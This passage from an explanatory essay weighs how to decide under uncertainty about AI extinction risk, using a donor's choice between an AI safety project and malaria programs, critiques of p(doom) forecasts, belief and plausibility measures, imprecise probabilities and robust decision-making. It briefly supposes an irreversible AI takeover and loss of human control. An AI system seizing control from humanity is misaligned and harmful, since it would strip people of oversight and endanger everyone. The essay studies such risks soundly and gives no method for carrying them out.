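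The 6.5% chance of picking the worse option is probably too low for a project that the donor found by ranking many others. Shrinking the estimate toward a prior gave chances between 8% and 34%. But even a one-in-three chance can be worth taking, because the donor loses at most 2,000 lives if the project is worthless and gains 38,000 if the estimate is right. If those were the only two possibilities, the donor should fund the project as long as the estimate has more than a 5% chance of being right. But anyone can lower that 5% by claiming that the project would save more lives, so it is safer to judge how large the error might be before calculating how much error the decision can tolerate.

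### Whether better information could change the choice

The donor could also wait and find out more. Under the assumptions behind the 6.5%, when the AI project is worse than the malaria programs, it saves about 960 fewer lives on average. A study that revealed the project's true value would let the donor avoid that loss, so it is worth 0.065 × 960, or about 62 lives. Malaria programs could save that many for about $310,000, so the donor shouldn't pay more than that even for perfect information.

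Information is worth much more near the break-even point. If the same project cost $50 million, the malaria programs could save 10,000 people with that money, so the project would be worse if the estimate were more than four times too high. The chance of that would rise to 24%, and perfect information would be worth about 1,400 lives, or $7 million.

Real studies are far from perfect, and most research on p(doom) could not change this donor's decision. A new survey that lowered the estimate from 5% to 4% would make no difference, because the estimate would have to fall to 0.25% to change the decision. The Forecasting Research Institute's worried and skeptical groups expected even the best new evidence before 2030 to narrow the gap between their estimates by only about one percentage point. The donor would probably learn more by asking what similar projects had achieved with $10 million.

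### Whether the choice can be reversed

People need less evidence for a choice they can undo. The donor could give the AI project $2 million for its first year and keep the other $8 million. If the project goes badly, the remaining money can still save 1,600 people from malaria.

Some choices about AI can't be reversed. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, it can't recall the copies. Growiec and Prettner expect an AI takeover to be irreversible because AI's abilities would keep growing much faster than people's. In their model, a planner acting for all humanity may prefer to give up transformative AI altogether if nobody can reduce the extinction risk to zero.

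That result depends on the assumption that well-being levels off as people get richer. If well-being can rise without limit, enough economic growth can outweigh the chance of extinction, though the planner would still pay a great deal to lower that chance. So whether to build such AI can depend on the value of extra wealth as well as on p(doom).

Doorn (2025), in *Assessing risk management interventions from the perspective of intergenerational justice*, discusses measures that trade a risk now against a risk later, and stresses keeping options open and avoiding irreversible losses. Caution can also cause irreversible losses. Even if a government later lifts a pause on AI development, people may have died waiting for a medicine that AI would have helped to find.

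### The case against p(doom) in public policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to basing public policy on these numbers, though not to a donor using them. They are especially concerned with laws that limit what people may do, such as a ban on releasing open AI models. They hold that a democratic government must be able to justify such a law to the people it burdens, and that a forecaster's number is not a justification. If the two of them announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, everyone would ask for their evidence.

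They think a forecaster can convince a skeptic in only three ways, and that all of them fail for AI extinction:

- Induction relies on similar past cases. A car insurer's estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it uses for comparison, which is good enough. For AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
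- Deduction relies on a trusted model. Scientists can estimate the risk from giant asteroids because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and can work out how rare larger ones must be. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin farming. Nobody has a comparable model of AI and the governments that might regulate it.
- A good track record lets a forecaster skip the explanation. But skill at predicting elections is little evidence of skill at predicting something so unlike an election.

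Narayanan and Kapoor add that a track record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster gets the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

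These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck on ordinary events hides the difference on rare ones. If they answered the same questions, that luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough with the logarithmic score. A test using only events with a true probability below 1% would need about 1,000 forecasts. Someone could run such a test on industrial accidents, for example, though it would be a big project. It still wouldn't show that the winner is good at estimating AI risk.

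Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and in parts of the AI safety community a high p(doom) signals commitment to the cause. They mention that people may also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but don't examine those reasons because they place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others. That rule is reasonable in a debate about restrictions, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know the actual risk.

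Narayanan and Kapoor do think forecasts of AI's test results and economic effects can be useful for policy, since forecasters can build a track record on such questions. So far, they have mostly underestimated AI progress. The definitions in these questions also need care. Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question was about graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought it meant little for policy.

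### What numbers add

Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defends putting probabilities on one-off events. Suppose a team of experts concludes that a Mars landing before 2050 is "unlikely". A space agency might act very differently on a 5% chance than on a 25% chance, so it needs the number. Alexander also points to Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters. If they give an event a 17% chance, a trader who uses that figure will do better over time than one who guesses. Alexander suggests that anyone who objects to calling the 17% a probability can call it a "shmrobability" and use it the same way.

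People often complain that a numerical probability implies more knowledge than the forecaster has. Alexander responds by comparing a fair coin, a coin biased in an unknown direction, and an unknown process whose outcomes someone has arbitrarily labeled heads and tails. The right probability of heads is 50% in all three cases, although we know much more about the fair coin. A probability describes only the balance between outcomes, so anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask separately.

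This is a good defense of the practice in general, but Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept it. They object only that current estimates of the risk of extinction from AI aren't good enough to base laws on. The Samotsvety argument doesn't resolve this objection because it relies on a track record, which Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody has for extinction.

A product manager at Metaculus replied to them more directly, arguing that numbers show how people would change their minds. In the manager's example, a skeptic puts the risk from AI at one in a million and a worried person puts it at 10%. AI then helps someone shut down the US power grid for a day, an event the skeptic had given a 1% chance and the worried person 80%. The skeptic's estimate rises to 1 in 1,000, while the worried person's rises only to 10.2%.

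The skeptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack, followed by a 1 in 1,000 risk, already gives 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the skeptic's original figure. This mistake supports the manager's argument, because nobody could have found it if the skeptic had only said "very unlikely".

Probability estimates are less useful to someone who doesn't understand the situation. *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* compares a poker player who knows the game, and should work out the odds of an opponent's hand, with one who has never heard of playing cards and should start by asking what the rules are. According to the essay, we can accept a forecaster's long-range probabilities if the forecaster does well on short-range questions, we understand why, and the distant events work in a similar way. For human extinction from AI, we have some evidence about short-range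 forecasts but almost none about whether the same skill applies to long-range ones.

### Whether refusing a number implies one

The usual reply to these doubts is that people have to decide anyway. The poker essay quotes someone called Arden, who argues that people will rely on rough probabilities whether or not they say so, and that stating them should improve their reasoning.

The break-even test shows how low a risk must be to justify refusing to act on it. Suppose a law would cost $100 billion and cut the risk that AI kills everyone by a tenth, and the government would pay $1 million to save a life. If it counts all 8 billion people, a tenth of their lives is worth $800 trillion. The law costs 1/8,000 of that, so it is worth passing if the risk is above 1 in 8,000.

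If the government counts only 340 million Americans, the threshold is about 0.3%. A government that rejects the law either thinks the risk is below its threshold or has another objection, such as doubting that the law would remove a tenth of the risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a refusal need not express a probability. A jury that acquits a defendant is finding only that the prosecution hasn't met its burden of proof, not that the defendant is probably innocent. This is a fair reply, but societies set that burden partly by weighing the harm of convicting the innocent against the harm of acquitting the guilty, and the harm of wrongly ignoring an extinction risk is enormous.

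Narayanan and Kapoor's own proposal is harder to defend on this point. They want policies "compatible with a range of possible estimates of AI risk" that help even if the risk is negligible. A law requiring companies to protect their AI models from thieves might qualify, since theft is costly anyway. But a government that passes only laws worth having at zero risk will pass the same laws as one that is certain the risk is zero. A reader commenting on the essay asks why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. The reader also doubts that Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI would probably increase the risk when they are so uncertain about it.

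Another reader points out that a p(doom) usually includes a guess about what governments and companies will do to prevent the catastrophe, which is a problem for both sides. If someone says 1% because they expect strict laws, it makes no sense to cite the 1% as a reason not to pass them. To judge a law, a government needs estimates of the risk with and without it.

### Belief and Plausibility

Alexander recommends asking separately how much evidence supports a probability. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, Lohn (2026) puts that question in numerical terms. Lohn imagines that you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, and asks how likely the next roll is to show a star.

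| Measure | What it counts | Value for a star |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Sides that you know have a star | 1/6 |
| Probability | Stars among the sides you have seen | 1/3 |
| Plausibility | Sides that could have a star | 4/6 |

The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from ignorance about the three unseen sides. If you had seen all six, the three measures would be equal.

For AI, Lohn describes an expert's view with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). Belief is *C*, Plausibility is *C + I*, and:

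*probability = C ÷ (C + N)*

Two experts with very different views can then give the same p(doom):

| *C*, *N*, *I* | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.75, 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.001, 0.003, 0.996 | 0.1% | 25% | 99.7% |

The expert in the top row claims to know everything relevant and thinks the outcome depends on chance. The expert in the bottom row has hardly any evidence either way. If both found a little more evidence of danger, adding 0.003 to *C*, the first expert's probability would barely change, while the second's would rise from 25% to 57%. That matters for the information test, because research is much more likely to change the second expert's advice.

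The worried and skeptical groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's project put the risk at 25% and 0.1%. Using the same arithmetic, Lohn shows that both groups could have a Belief of 0.05%, with the whole 250-fold gap coming from how much evidence each sees against a catastrophe. Nobody asked the groups for their Beliefs, so this is only a possibility. Lohn wants policymakers to ask experts not only for a probability, but also how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

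Those questions take little time to ask, but it is less clear what to do with the answers. In the worked funding estimate, the bottom row's probability of 25% gives a cost of $50 per expected life, while its Belief gives $12,500 and its Plausibility about $12.50. The donor would fund the AI project based on the probability or the Plausibility, but the malaria programs based on the Belief. Plausibility is high for anything that people know little about, so a policy based on it would have the same fault as assigning every danger a minimum probability.

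Combining experts' views requires more choices. Lohn gives an example of two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If they assign the rest to ignorance, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 32%. If they assign it to certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the combined Belief is 3% under one standard rule and 4.2% under another. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange and conflicting results, and that experts have had less practice with these measures than with probabilities. The brief mainly aims to help people explain what they don't know, and it is more useful for that than for calculation.

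### Ranges of probabilities

Philosophers have a related approach called imprecise probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* represents a person's belief as a set of probability functions, each of which the person updates on new evidence. People often summarize the set by the lowest and highest probabilities it gives a claim, though this leaves out some information.

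Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) argues that a perfectly rational person would always have exact probabilities. Suppose someone offers you two bets in a row on the same event. One pays $15 if the event happens and costs you $10 if it doesn't, and the other does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a $5 profit, so refusing both is a mistake. Anyone with an exact probability will want at least one of the bets. But if your probability is "somewhere between 10% and 80%", each bet looks bad on part of that range, and you could seemingly refuse both without being irrational. Defenders of such ranges reply that Elga asks too much, since a person can reasonably judge the second bet by what is still available at that point.

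The dispute has practical consequences. In July 2026 a forum post also called *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* sided with Elga to resist the conclusion that people who want to help everyone equally have no justification for preferring any action over another. That conclusion relies on probabilities being imprecise.

A donor who uses a range of probabilities also needs a rule for making decisions. Suppose the donor thinks the risk is between 0.1% and 20% and accepts the project's stated share. The AI project would save between 800 and 160,000 expected lives, compared with 2,000 for the malaria programs.

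| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Liberal: allow any option that is best on at least one probability in the range | Either option |
| MaxMinEU: choose the option with the better worst case | Malaria programs |
| HurwiczEU: choose by a weighted average of the worst and best cases | AI project, if the best case gets more than about 0.75% of the weight |
| Conservative: allow only options that are best on every probability | Neither option |

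In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) object that all these rules give too much weight to a few probabilities. Under the Liberal rule, a single probability can justify an option that looks terrible on all the others. MaxMinEU and HurwiczEU depend only on the extremes, however many views lie between them.

### Robust decision-making

Robust decision-making, which Lempert and colleagues developed at the research organization RAND, looks for options that do reasonably well across many possible futures. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. Analysts list the options and the main uncertainties, use a computer to test every option in many futures, and look for the conditions under which each fails. They then try to design a new option that avoids those failures.

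Mogensen and Thorstad give the example of a 2000 study in which David Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, and a combination of the two across 1,611 futures. The futures differed in factors such as how quickly people learn about new technology. The combination did best if there was at least a moderate chance of severe climate damage and at least a moderate chance that markets don't behave as simple economic theory assumes. Readers could use that result without agreeing on either probability.

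The donor can do something similar by hand. The table shows expected lives saved with $10 million if the estimate for the AI project is right, if both uncertain inputs are 5 times too high, and if both are 10 times too high. The staged option gives the project $2 million first, on the assumption that the first year will reveal which of the three cases is true. The donor then gives the other $8 million wherever it will save more lives.

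| Option | Estimate right | Inputs 5 times too high | Inputs 10 times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria programs | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| AI project | 40,000 | 1,600 | 400 |
| Half to each | 21,000 | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| Staged | 40,000 | 1,920 | 1,680 |

If "reasonably well" means at least half as good as the best option in each column, the even split passes in every column, while the malaria programs and the AI project each fail in one. The even split was bound to pass, because splitting evenly between two options always achieves at least half of what the better one would. If the standard is 80%, the even split passes only in the middle column and does worse than either option alone. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance from the method's developers on where to set the standard.

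The staged option passes in every column at both standards. This is the method at its best, because the table led to a new option that is better than a compromise between the old ones. But staging works only if the first year is informative, and while a year of work may show whether a research group is competent, it won't show whether AI would have killed everyone.

Mogensen and Thorstad also question whether the method avoids probabilities. Preferring an option because it does well in more futures treats every future as equally important, which is much like treating them as equally likely. Adding another column of bad news for the AI project would make the malaria programs look more robust, even though nothing about the world had changed. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a possible defense for analysts who count probability distributions instead of futures. If no distribution is uniquely correct,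 counting them doesn't imply how likely each is to be correct. They aren't sure readers will accept this, and they think the objection is harder to answer when analysts count futures, because exactly one future will happen.

They do find a reason to look for options that are good enough rather than those that are most often best. Suppose each probability distribution is a voter choosing between climate policies. If 60% prefer a combined policy and 40% prefer a tax, the combined policy wins. If someone then adds a slightly different combined policy and the 60% split evenly between the two, the tax wins with 40%, although no voter has changed their mind about it. Letting voters approve every policy they find acceptable avoids this problem.

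### When several options are left

The most common complaint about all these methods is that they don't settle what to do. The Liberal rule lets the donor choose either option, and Lohn's three measures can support different decisions. Lempert and colleagues wrote that robust decision-making "does not determine the best strategy." A legislature has to vote yes or no, and a single probability at least gives it an answer.

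Lempert and colleagues reply that the purpose is to reduce a complicated problem to a few important trade-offs, which the people responsible can then weigh. They accept that maximizing expected value is right when the risks are well understood, but when they aren't, an exact answer may only reflect whichever probability someone happened to put in. Mogensen and Thorstad add that people can rule out options that don't do reasonably well across many futures, then choose among the rest on other grounds. They also point out that nobody has yet been able to observe the long-run results of these methods, so their supporters don't have a track record either.

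Narrowing the list can make the remaining choice much easier. If the donor's standard is 80% and the inputs are either right or 10 times too high, both the malaria programs and the staged option would save at least 1,680 lives in the bad case. The staged option saves 320 fewer lives than the malaria programs in that case, but 38,000 more if the inputs are right. The donor should therefore choose the staged option unless the chance that the inputs are right is below about 1 in 120. The donor can judge that without an exact p(doom).
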